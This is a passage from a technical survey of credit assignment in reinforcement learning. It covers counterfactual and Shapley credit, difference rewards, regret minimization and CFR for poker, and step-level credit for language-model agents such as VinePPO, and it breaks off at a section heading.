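CCA learned to open the door quickly and reliably, while an actor-critic method needed about 3 billion steps to open it 80% of the time. CCA also did better than both versions of Hindsight Credit Assignment. When every apple was worth 1, the actor-critic method solved the task as well as CCA did. In one version of the summary network, the weight it gives each moment in the run can be inspected. It put most weight on the steps just after the agent collected an apple and very little on the door, as needed to separate luck from skill in this task.

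In the last experiment, each run mixed several small tasks, and the agent often learned the result of a choice only after it had moved on to other tasks. With six tasks, whose rewards ranged from 2 to 100, CCA solved all six in under 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic method had reliably solved only the two with rewards of 80 and 100, because variation in those rewards hid the smaller ones. CCA did worse on the small-reward tasks when the experimenters gave the summary network less information about the future, so it works best when learning can wait until the end of a long run.

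### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* describes a system as a set of equations. Each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and of *exogenous* variables, which represent chance and have no causes within the model. For the coin example, one equation is enough:

$$G = r(A) + 10\,U$$

where $r(A)$ is 1 for A and 0 for B, and $U$ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. In these terms, an intervention averages over $U$, while a counterfactual infers $U$ from the record and keeps it fixed.

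Mesnard and colleagues prove that CCA's values are counterfactual in this strict sense under certain conditions. $\Phi$ must be independent of the action, and the causal model must be *faithful*, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal structure makes them so, not because separate effects happen to cancel. The average return for an action, given $\Phi$, then equals the return that action would have produced, given what $\Phi$ reveals about the run. The agent doesn't need to learn a model of the environment.

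The backwards coin from the first section, which subtracts 10 on heads after A instead of adding it, shows why faithfulness matters. If the record contains only actions and returns, CCA can use "the return was high" as $\Phi$, because a high return is equally likely after either action in both the original and backwards worlds. After a run with B that returned −10, CCA's value for A is −9 in both worlds. This is the right counterfactual in the original world, but in the backwards world A would have returned 11. The backwards world's model isn't faithful because the action affects whether the return is high, but its effects on heads and on tails cancel exactly.

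Mesnard and colleagues argue that a wrong counterfactual does no harm if the aim is to choose well on average. They imagine a drug that cures two-thirds of patients, when one-third would recover without it. In one model, the drug never hurts anyone. In another, it cures patients of two genetic types and prevents those of a third from recovering. A treated patient who recovers had an even chance of recovering anyway under the first model, but wouldn't have recovered without the drug under the second. The average benefit is one-third in both models, so the policy update is correct with either. Mesnard and colleagues prefer the first because its credit has a variance of 1/6 instead of 1. But low variance doesn't justify choosing a model if the purpose is to judge whether the drug saved this patient.

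CCA's credit estimates can also be noisier than COCOA's. In the version of the coin example where the flip decides which action earns a reward of 10, CCA gives A a credit of +5 after heads and −5 after tails, even if it conditions on the flip, while COCOA gives A a credit of 0 each time.

### Shapley credit

CCA credits one action at a time. If several actions produced a result together, their separate effects may not add up to the total. Suppose an agent takes a key, opens a door and earns a reward of 1. If it had skipped either action, it would have earned nothing, so each action seems to deserve credit for the full reward, and the total credit is twice the reward.

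Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, divide the total using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Here the players are the actions in a run. For any set $Z$ of actions, let $f(Z)$ be the actual return minus the return after replacing every action in $Z$. The credit for action $t$ in a run of $T$ steps is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \text{ without } t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\big]$$

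where $|Z|$ is the number of actions in $Z$. This is the average extra loss from replacing action $t$, over every order in which the actions could be replaced one by one. The credits always add up to the actual return minus the return with every action replaced.

In the key example, replacing either action or both loses 1. Replacing the key action therefore loses 1 if it comes first in the order and nothing more if it comes second, because replacing the door action has already lost the reward. The key action gets $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$, and so does opening the door.

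Li and colleagues set four criteria for causal credit:

- **Admissibility:** an action that didn't affect the outcome gets zero.
- **Power:** an action that did affect it gets a credit other than zero.
- **Normality:** between actions with equal effects, credit is larger when the alternatives used for comparison are more probable.
- **Effect scaling:** with the same alternatives, a larger effect earns more credit.

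They claim to prove that Shapley credit meets all four, but in their proof for power they overlook that positive and negative terms can cancel. Suppose a light comes on only if two switches are in different positions. The agent leaves both down, and the replacement actions would put both up. Moving either switch alone would have turned on the light, but moving both would not. Each action gets a credit of $\tfrac12 \times (-1) + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0$, although each affected the outcome.

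The replacements come from a *reference policy*, which could choose at random, be some fixed policy, or be the agent's own current policy, which Li and colleagues use for training. The choice can greatly change how much credit a step gets. They tested this on a 13-step solution to a small maze with a key and a locked door. When the reference policy was random, nearly every step got a similar share, because one mistake would usually have made the run fail. When it walked straight towards the goal and ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, since that policy would have taken them anyway. In both cases, picking up the key got about as much credit as opening the door.

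### Simulating the other runs

A run of 100 steps has about $10^{30}$ possible sets of actions to replace, so Li and colleagues sample a few sets and simulate one alternative run for each. A simulated run gives information about every action at once. The simulation follows three rules:

1. If an action is in the set, the reference policy chooses a replacement.
2. If it isn't, the agent repeats its original action as long as the simulated state matches the recorded one. In a different state, its own policy chooses again.
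3. If the state and action both match the record, the simulation reuses the recorded reward and next state. Otherwise it draws new ones at random.

The last rule means that changing the action also redraws the luck. Suppose the agent picked B, saw heads and earned 10, all in the same step. Half of the simulated runs pick B again and reproduce the 10. The other half pick A and flip again, for an average return of 1. The lucky B therefore gets an average credit of +4.5, although its true advantage is −0.5. If the payment comes one step later, from a state that doesn't show the action, the simulation reuses the recorded flip and the credit is −0.5. An appendix to the same work describes a similar coin task in which the action's credit has no variance, but this result requires keeping the flip fixed, which the procedure wouldn't do within a single step.

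Li and colleagues justify the rule by assuming that the randomness for each combination of state and action is independent of the rest. Any Markov decision process can be given such a causal model without changing its best policy. As in the drug example, the choice of model doesn't affect average behaviour, but it determines the answer for a particular run.

They also claim that replacing the rewards with Shapley credit leaves the average policy update unchanged. Their proof multiplies the sum of all the credits by the update terms of all the actions, but their stated result multiplies each action's update term by that action's credit alone, and the two can differ. Suppose an agent takes the key half the time and, when it has the key, opens the door half the time. Opening the door then has an advantage of +0.5, but its average Shapley credit is +0.375, because in some simulated runs the agent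 has no key and the door action makes no difference. The credit still has the right sign, so in this example the agent learns the same behaviour, but more slowly at the door.

The need for a simulator is a more practical limit. The agent has to return to recorded situations and try a different action, which is easy in a board game but usually impossible for a robot or in a conversation with a person. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and test only on small simulated tasks.

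### Skill versus Luck and Combinatorial Lock

Li and colleagues combined Shapley credit with PPO and a memory that replays the highest-credit parts of past runs. They compared it with ordinary PPO, REINFORCE and eight credit assignment methods, including CCA, COCOA, RUDDER and Synthetic Returns.

In Skill versus Luck, a run lasts 100 steps and the first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, chance determines this early in the run, and no later action matters. Without other noise, several rivals matched or beat the Shapley method over 50 repeats. When random noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, the Shapley method succeeded more often than all of them and needed at most a quarter as many runs. Simulating one alternative for each real run doubled the steps per run, but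 the total number of steps was still lower.

In a related test with larger noise, only the first of 100 actions matters. The Shapley method succeeded in all 1,000 repeats, REINFORCE in about 58% of them, and PPO in 5%.

Combinatorial Lock tests delay instead of noise. The agent must make the correct choice at every step of a chain to earn a reward of 1 at the end, and at each step it can quit for a smaller immediate reward. All methods began with one successful run in memory, so the test measured how well they learned from a success rather than whether they could find one. Only the Shapley method still worked on chains longer than 10 steps, and the others had all failed by 15. It also failed when either the Shapley credit or the special memory was removed. Even the full method did worse on the longest chains, up to 25 steps, because a random replacement nearly always breaks the successful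 sequence.

Here the method simulated 16 alternatives for every real run, so each run took 17 times as many steps. It needed fewer real runs than the competing methods, but not less simulation in total. Neither benchmark included a competing method that also restarts the simulator from recorded states, for example to try each action several times and average the results. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from dividing credit by Shapley's formula and how much from restarting the simulator.

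### Which methods are counterfactual?

Li and colleagues object that earlier work, including HCA, COCOA and CCA, uses "counterfactual" to mean conditioning on later events, rather than in the sense causal theory defines. The objection is fair for HCA and COCOA, whose ratios average over chance.

This criticism is less fair to CCA, because Mesnard and colleagues define counterfactuals with a structural causal model and prove when CCA's values match them. The match covers only the part of the run that $\Phi$ captures, and it depends on the learned $\Phi$ being independent of the action. But in the coin example, CCA holds the flip fixed, while the Shapley simulation may flip again. Shapley credit is counterfactual within the causal model chosen for it, and we can't tell from environment data whether that model is right.

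### Several agents with one reward

When a team receives a single reward, giving it to every member also reinforces those who did nothing useful. A *difference reward* compares the team's result with what it would have been without the agent:

$$D_i = R(\text{whole team}) - R(\text{team without } i)$$

Some versions replace the agent's action with a default instead of removing the agent. Both approaches require knowing or simulating what the team's result would have been with that change.

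COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids the extra simulation with a critic that estimates $Q$ for the actions of all the agents together. Each agent's baseline keeps the others' actions fixed and averages over its own:

$$\text{Adv}_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{\text{others}}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid s)\,Q(s, a', a_{\text{others}})$$

This is the same calculation as in the coin example, with the other agents in place of the coin. Mesnard and colleagues list it among the methods that use hand-chosen information in the baseline. The calculation is valid because agents that choose at the same moment can't affect each other's choices. The critic has to be accurate even for rare combinations of actions, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

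Comparisons of this kind can miss contributions when agents duplicate each other's work. Suppose two agents both press a button to open a gate that needs only one press, and the team earns a reward of 1 when the gate opens.

| Who presses | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only agent 1 | 1 |
| Only agent 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either agent changes nothing, because the other still opens the gate. Both difference rewards are therefore zero, and neither agent gets credit, even though at least one of them had to press for the run to succeed. COMA also gives both agents zero in this run.

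The agents can still learn to press, but each learns only from runs in which the other doesn't press. If each presses 90% of the time, COMA's baseline in those runs is 0.9, so pressing gets +0.1 and not pressing gets −0.9. In the other 90% of runs, neither choice gets any credit.

Shapley credit would give each agent ½, because replacing the first agent in the order doesn't change the reward, replacing the second lowers it by 1, and each agent is second in half the orders. This split better describes who was responsible, but zero is the right credit for deciding what one agent should do while the other keeps pressing, because that agent's press adds nothing.

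### Removing a language-model agent

A different team, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, applied difference rewards to two language models that solve mathematics problems together. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer the problem without the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the reward for the joint answer minus the reward for the Solver's own answer:

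| Joint answer | Solver alone | Shared reward | Thinker's credit in CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 | +1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

This comparison can't be made for the Solver, because removing the Solver leaves no final answer. The Solver instead learns from a mixture of the joint and solo results.

CCPO isn't strictly counterfactual either, because the Solver writes a new answer with new random choices. If the Thinker's text has no effect and the Solver is right half the time, the Thinker still gets +1 in a quarter of the runs and −1 in another quarter. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result doesn't bias the Thinker's update, as long as the solo answer doesn't depend on the Thinker's text. They also show that the subtraction reduces variance only if the solo result is a better baseline than zero.

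GRPO, the optimizer in CCPO's main experiments, already subtracts the group average from each reward. If the Solver alone always gets a problem right, CCPO subtracts 1 from every reward in the group. Subtracting the group average cancels this, so without further changes the Thinker's update would be the same as with a shared reward. But CCPO reshapes and normalizes the credit before it reaches the optimizer, so any benefit over a shared reward on such a problem has to come from those steps.

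The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training with GRPO, on 500 problems from MATH and on a set of AMC competition problems in which one problem is worth 2.5 points:

| Model | MATH, shared reward | MATH, CCPO | AMC, shared reward | AMC, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
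| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did better than the shared reward on MATH with all four models, but only by 5 to 11 problems out of 500. On the AMC set, it solved four to six more problems with three models and five fewer with the fourth. With a different optimizer, GSPO, it raised the smallest Qwen model's MATH score from 57.8% to 59.2% but lowered OLMo 3-7B's from 87.0% to 84.4%. CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward because of the extra answers and checks, and Li and colleagues didn't compare the two at equal computation. They conclude that giving separate roles their own credit is useful for training such teams, but they don't claim that one way of assigning it is best for every model and set of problems.

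## Regret as a calculated quantity

In learning theory, *regret* is the total reward that the best fixed alternative would have earned minus the total reward the agent earned. In much of the theory, the agent never calculates it.

### Regret as the analyst's measure

The usual setting is the *multi-armed bandit*, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the agent plays one machine and sees only what that machine pays. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, define the regret after $n$ rounds as

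$$R_n = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^n X_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^n X_{I_t,t}$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is what machine $i$ pays, or would have paid, in round $t$, and $I_t$ is the machine the agent chose. The alternative is "fixed" because it plays the same machine in every round. In the original coin example, A earns exactly 1 more than B on any flip, so an agent's regret after 100 runs is the number of times it chose B.

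Regret can be positive even when the agent had no way to do better. In the version of the coin example where the flip decides which action earns 10 and which earns nothing, every policy earns 500 on average over 100 runs. But one side of the coin usually comes up more often than the other, and always choosing the action that earned 10 on that side would have earned about 540 on average. The expected regret of about 40 is therefore due entirely to luck.

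For this reason, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi mainly use *pseudo-regret* when payouts are random, which compares the agent with the machine that is best on average. In this coin example it is zero. In general it is

$$\bar R_n = \sum_i \Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)]$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the best machine's average payout and machine $i$'s, and $T_i(n)$ is the number of times the agent played machine $i$. Suppose one machine pays 1 with a probability of 60% and another with a probability of 50%. If the agent plays the worse machine 200 times in 1,000 rounds on average, its pseudo-regret is $0.1 \times 200 = 20$. An analyst who knows the two probabilities can do this sum, but the agent can't, because it doesn't know the gap.

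The agent can keep its regret low without calculating it. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method adds a bonus for uncertainty to each machine's average payout so far and plays the machine with the highest total. For payouts between 0 and 1, the total is

$$\text{average payout}_i + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha \ln t}{2\,T_i}}$$

With $\alpha = 3$, a machine that averaged 0.6 over 900 plays scores about 0.71, and one that averaged 0.5 over 100 plays scores about 0.82, so the agent tries the second again. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that with $\alpha$ above 2, pseudo-regret, which the agent's program never computes, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

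The definition is harder to interpret when payouts depend on what the agent did earlier. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi imagine a rigged casino whose owner watches a gambler and sets each machine's payout accordingly. Regret compares the gambler's winnings with what one machine would have paid at the settings the owner chose. But if the gambler had played that machine every time, the owner might have chosen other settings, so the regret formula doesn't always show what would have happened.

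### Regret matching

An agent can calculate its regret if it knows what its other actions would have earned. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) introduced regret matching, a method that uses this number to choose actions. The agent adds up its regret for not having taken each action and chooses its next action with probabilities proportional to the positive totals. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

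Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, work through the method for rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The agent plays rock and loses to paper. Against paper, it would have drawn with paper and won with scissors, so its regrets are $0-(-1)=1$ for paper and $1-(-1)=2$ for scissors. Its regret for rock, the action it took, is 0. It therefore plays paper next with a probability of 1/3 and scissors with a probability of 2/3. In their example it then plays scissors and loses to rock:

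| Round | Agent | Opponent | Regret for rock, paper, scissors | Total regret | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |

REINFORCE would learn less from the first round. If its policy started with equal probabilities, a return of −1 would make rock less likely and raise paper and scissors by equal amounts. Regret matching distinguishes between paper and scissors because the agent knows the rules and saw the opponent's move. The regret is also counterfactual in the strict sense, because the opponent moved at the same time and couldn't have reacted to a different choice.

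An opponent who knew the agent was using regret matching could exploit it in a single round. After round 1, for example, playing rock would win two times out of three. Neller and Lanctot therefore recommend using the method in self-play, where a program plays both sides and uses the average of its policies over all rounds. The policy in any one round is erratic, but in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages approach a *Nash equilibrium*. At that point, neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to play each move a third of the time.

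Hart and Mas-Colell note that the agent must know its own payoff function and the history of play. Their later paper, *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describes a modified version for an agent that knows only its available actions and the payoffs it has received. Such an agent must use its own past results to estimate what the other actions would have earned.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

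Poker is harder than rock-paper-scissors because players make several decisions in a row without seeing each other's cards. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) extended regret minimization to such games with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). CFR runs a separate copy of regret matching at every *information set*, a group of game positions that look the same to the player whose turn it is. For example, a player who holds a 2 and sees a bet is in the same information set whichever card the opponent holds.

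Let $h$ be one of the positions in information set $I$, and let $z$ be one of the endings that can follow it, worth $u(z)$ to the player. Under the current policies, the counterfactual value of the position is

$$v(h) = \sum_z P_{\text{others}}(h)\,P(z \mid h)\,u(z)$$

$P_{\text{others}}(h)$ is the probability that chance and the other players lead the game to $h$. It leaves out the player's own earlier actions, as if the player had deliberately steered towards $h$. This is what "counterfactual" means in the method's name. The update then has three steps:

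1. Calculate the regret for each action $a$, where $v(h;a)$ is the value if the player takes $a$ at $I$ and follows its current policy elsewhere: $r(I,a) = \sum_{h \in I}[v(h;a) - v(h)]$.
2. Add this to the total from earlier iterations: $R(I,a) \leftarrow R(I,a) + r(I,a)$.
3. Set the new probability of each action in proportion to its positive total: $\pi(a \mid I) = \max(R(I,a),0)\,/\sum_b \max(R(I,b),0)$.

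Kuhn poker, a game with three cards numbered 1 to 3, is small enough to show the calculation. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Suppose player 1 has the 2 and passes, and player 2 bets another chip. Player 1 can now pass again and lose 1 chip, or call the bet and win or lose 2 chips. Assume player 2 always bets with the 3 and bluffs half the time with the 1.

| Player 2's card | Probability from chance and player 2 | Result of passing | Result of calling |
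|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 | −1 | +2 |
| 3 | 1/6 × 1 = 1/6 | −1 | −2 |
| Weighted total | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/6 |

If player 1 currently passes and calls equally often, the value of the information set is −5/24. The regret is +1/24 for calling and −1/24 for passing. If this is the first iteration, player 1 will always call here in the next one.

The regret for calling is the advantage of calling multiplied by a weight. The advantage is 1/6, which is how much more calling is worth than player 1's current policy once player 1 faces the bet. The weight is 1/4, the probability that chance and player 2 bring about that situation. Player 1 must also pass on its first turn to get there, but the weight leaves out the probability that it does, so it stays at 1/4 instead of shrinking to 1/40 even if player 1 passes only 10% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)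 explains that this choice keeps the program learning about situations it rarely enters.

This regret measures the effect of an intervention, in the first section's terms, because it averages over player 2's possible cards and moves. The strict counterfactual for one hand would depend on the card player 2 actually held. If that card was the 1, calling would have earned 3 more than passing.

Zinkevich and colleagues show that reducing regret separately at each information set also reduces it for the whole game. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) notes that this guarantee assumes a player never forgets what it has seen or done. Total regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of iterations, so cutting average regret to a tenth can take a hundred times as many iterations. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization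 for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that counterfactual regret minimization is often faster than this in practice.

### From poker programs to current variants

Zinkevich and colleagues used CFR to solve simplified versions of limit Texas hold'em with up to $10^{12}$ states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. In 2015, researchers announced that they had essentially solved the full two-player limit game with Cepheus, a program trained for 68 days on 4,800 processors using a variant called CFR+. Two years later, DeepStack and Libratus beat professional players at the much larger no-limit game. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, Libratus and the later program Pluribus computed their basic strategies with versions of CFR that sample parts of the game instead of going through all of it.

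CFR+ differs from the original CFR mainly by resetting negative regret totals to zero after every iteration. If an action's total regret is −50, ordinary CFR normally won't choose it until that total has risen by more than 50. With CFR+, a single positive regret is enough for the action to be chosen again. Discounted CFR gives less weight to old regrets, and predictive CFR+ also uses a prediction of the next regret.

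Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR+. They selected versions by *exploitability*, the average amount a player could gain by switching to its best reply. After 1,000 iterations, the resulting algorithm had lower exploitability than seven existing variants on 15 of 18 small games. They had used four of the 18 games to select it, and some of its complexity suited those games in particular. A simpler version only left the first 500 iterations out of the average policy, discarded negative regrets almost at once, and predicted future regrets. Compared with the full algorithm, its exploitability was typically about six times higher on the four selection games but about 24% lower on the others.

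Other recent work makes CFR faster or replaces its tables with neural networks. On one poker endgame, *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) reports reaching roughly one-seventh the exploitability of PokerRL, an open-source program, in the same computing time. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) trains networks to estimate cumulative advantages instead of storing a total for every information set. Its methods learned faster than earlier neural versions of CFR in most of the eight test games. Two policy gradient methods did well in Kuhn poker but poorly in the more complex games.

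### Regret in a maze

These algorithms use regret to find good policies. Broekens and Dai (2019), in *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*, instead wanted a number that behaves like the human emotion. (They present it as evidence for a broader theory that emotions are temporal-difference assessments, which a later section discusses.) After the agent has updated its estimates in response to a new outcome, its regret about action $A_t$ is

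$$\text{Regret}(A_t) = \max_b Q_{\text{new}}(S_t,b) - Q_{\text{new}}(S_t,A_t)$$

Regret is the difference in value between the action that is now best and the one the agent chose. If the chosen action is still the best, regret is zero, even if the outcome was disappointing.

They tested the formula in a small maze with a junction. The left arm led to candy worth 20 and the right arm to a target worth 30. The agent practised with Q-learning for 39 runs and learned to go right. They then lowered the target's reward to 29, 10 or −30 and let the agent walk to it once more. Finally, they updated the estimates along its path in one of three ways and calculated the regret for each action:

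| Update | Target now 29 | Target now 10 | Target now −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa, backwards along the path | None | Along the whole path, most near the target | Same pattern, but stronger |
| Q-learning, backwards along the path | None | Last action only | Last action only, but stronger |
| Re-sampling every action at each point on the path | None | Going right at the junction | Most at the junction, some in the right arm |

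Re-sampling measured the alternatives again under the new reward, so it was the only rule that placed the most regret on the junction, where going left would have led to the candy. The other two rules updated their estimates only for the actions the agent had taken and compared them with outdated estimates for the rest.

For example, suppose an agent in a simplified corridor can only go forward or back, and its estimates are accurate for a target worth 30. With Broekens and Dai's discount factor of 0.9, going forward on the last step is worth 30 and turning back is worth 24.3, because the agent could turn round again and reach the target. If the reward turns out to be only 10, their learning rate of 0.9 lowers the estimate for going forward to 12. The regret for the last step is therefore 24.3 − 12 = 12.3, although the 24.3 is still based on a target worth 30.

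Sarsa passes the 12 back to the previous step, whose estimate falls from 27 to 12.4. The estimate for turning back at that step is still 21.9, so the step also gets regret. Q-learning uses the highest estimate, so it passes back the outdated 24.3 instead. The previous step's estimate then falls only to 22.4, which is still above 21.9, so that step gets no regret.

Broekens and Dai judged that regret belonged at the junction by asking which action a person would hold responsible, but they didn't compare the numbers with people's reports of regret. Going right had also been the correct choice given everything the agent had learned, so this kind of regret doesn't distinguish a mistake from a good decision that turned out badly. The program calculated regret after the final update and didn't use it, so the calculation had no effect on the agent's behavior.

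### Regret as a larger penalty

In *Regret from cognition to code*, Dix and Kefalidou fed regret back into learning. Their program played a simplified version of the card game Pontoon, with cards worth 1 to 3 and a limit of 4 instead of 21. The player and the banker each start with one card and can take one more. The player wins only if its total is 4 or less and the banker's is either lower or over 4. A win scores 10 and a loss −10. There are only 81 possible games, and even the best strategy wins just over a third of the time.

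The basic learner keeps a table with a weight for each combination of starting cards and play, and adds the score of each game to the relevant weight. The regret module first works out what the other play would have scored. This is easy because the program deals both extra cards in every game, even if nobody takes them. After a loss, it replaces the score with

$$\text{adjusted score} = c_1 \times \text{score} - c_2 \times \text{regret}$$

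where regret is the best possible score minus the actual one. Suppose both constants are 1. A loss that the player couldn't have avoided still counts as −10. If the other play would have won, the regret is 20 and the loss counts as −30. The learner therefore changes its behaviour more after avoidable losses than after unlucky ones.

Dix and Kefalidou tried many settings and averaged 10,000 repeats of each. They scored performance from 0% for the worst possible strategy to 100% for the best. In a typical case, the basic learner reached 90.8% after 10,000 games and the learner with regret reached 95.3%. Regret improved the final result at every setting they tested. They claim it reduces the number of training games needed by a factor of 3 to 10, although in their detailed results the factor is 2.5 to 10 for the middle part of training.

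Some of this speed-up may come from larger updates rather than from knowing which losses were avoidable. One setting changed only the score for wins. In this game, no alternative can beat a win, so regret after a win is always zero and the module can only multiply the score by a constant. This setting also helped, though less than the others. A basic learner with equally large updates would be a fairer comparison.

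The game also suits the method unusually well, because it has a single decision and reveals exactly what the other play would have earned. In most of the tasks in earlier sections, the agent would have to estimate this. Dix and Kefalidou acknowledge that more complex situations may require uncertain inference about the alternatives, but they didn't test any such situations.

Their code stores the adjusted score in a variable named "emotion". The program adds this number to a weight in the table, which makes the same play more or less likely the next time those cards come up. The experiments measure how much this helps the program learn.

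## Credit assignment in language-model agents

A language model that solves a problem or operates a computer usually gets a single outcome reward at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure. GRPO then gives every token in the run the same advantage, so good steps share the blame for a failure with bad ones. This matters more as runs get longer. Zhang gives typical lengths for several benchmarks:

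| Task | Turns | Tokens | Decision points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 | 3–10 steps |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 1 | 1,000–5,000 | 5–20 steps |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more | 20–100 steps |
| Household tasks and online shopping in simulation (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 | 5–20 turns |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more | 20–100 turns or more |
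| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 | 50–100 turns |

In one SWE-bench set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Suppose a 64-turn run fails because of a wrong tool call in turn 3, and the other 63 turns are sound. If two of the eight runs in its group succeed, GRPO penalizes all 64 turns equally, with an advantage of −0.58.

Misplaced blame can cancel out over many runs. Suppose success depends on one turn, which the agent gets right half the time. The right choice on that turn always gets about +1 and the wrong one about −1. Every other turn gets +1 in half the runs and −1 in the rest, which averages to zero. Until the errors average out, though, each run makes dozens of irrelevant choices more or less likely at random.

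How much this slows learning is unclear. The noise in the signal for each action depends not only on the length of the run but also on the baseline, on how the agent's choices vary together and on which runs the policy produces. Zhang estimates that the signal is roughly 100 times worse in a run of 100 turns than in a single-turn task, but later in the same survey correctly says that length alone does not set any such multiplier. Zhang also describes a failure that the developers of RAGEN, a training framework for agents, named the "echo trap". Agents trained on whole-run rewards drifted into repeating the same safe action, such as calling one tool with the same input.

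### Tokens, steps and turns

Methods that divide the reward more finely differ in what they count as one action. Token credit treats each token as an action. Step credit treats a line of a derivation, or a similar stretch of reasoning, as one action. Turn credit treats the model's whole response as one action, and the environment then replies, for example with the result of a tool call.

Assigning credit to smaller units is not always better. Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, point out that "23", "+" and "45" mean little separately, while "23 + 45 = 68" is a complete piece of reasoning. Scoring tokens one by one also takes far more computation. But a turn can contain a plan, a choice of tool and some formatting, which rarely matter equally. Credit assignment for an agent therefore has to identify both which turns mattered and which tokens within them did. ArCHer,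 a 2024 method that Zhang covers, handles the two levels separately. A critic estimates $Q$ for whole turns, and the token-level update within each turn uses that estimate as its reward.

### Fresh continuations from an intermediate point

A language model working on a mathematics problem can easily return to the middle of a run and try again. Its state is the question plus the text so far, so anyone can feed that text back in and let the model continue. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, use this to replace PPO's critic. The method has three steps:

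1. At the boundary between two reasoning steps, feed the text so far back to the model and sample $K$ new continuations.
2. Use the share that reach the right answer as the value of that point.
3. Credit each step with the change in value from before it to after it.

Every token in a step gets the same credit. The new continuations serve only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on them directly.

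The table shows a made-up example of an answer that ends up wrong. The last column is the reward minus the average reward of 0.5. GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation to get the credit.

| Step | Chance of success before | Chance after | VinePPO credit | Whole-run credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Finds a useful substitution | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
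| Makes a sign error | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Writes the wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Whole-run credit would make the useful substitution less likely. VinePPO makes it more likely and puts most of the blame on the sign error.

The value estimates are unbiased even with one continuation per point, but they are noisy. With ten continuations and a true success rate of 50%, each value has a standard error of about 0.16, and the difference between two values has a standard error of about 0.22. A step that changed nothing could easily get a credit of ±0.2. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps have little or no effect on the chance of success, and much of the credit in a run may therefore be noise.

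VinePPO requires the model to generate extra text. With ten continuations from each of the four starting points in the table, the model writes 40 continuations to assess one answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the method with two models, of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K and MATH. Every method trained on 64 answers per question, and VinePPO generated its continuations in addition to these. Each round of training generally took longer with VinePPO, but it needed fewer rounds and exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods, including PPO and GRPO, up to 3.0 times faster. It also scored higher on test problems than they did at the same training accuracy.

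In the VinePPO experiments, PPO's usual critic barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. This helps explain why GRPO can drop the critic and still do well.

Zhang cites a 2026 result by Matteson that resuming a run by feeding its text back into the model can add noise to token credit, because this doesn't restore the model's exact internal state. Researchers can check for this by repeating supposedly identical branches and measuring how much they differ. If the agent uses tools, resuming a run also requires restoring the files, web pages and accounts it has changed, which can take minutes in a sandbox and may be impossible outside one.

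### Process reward models

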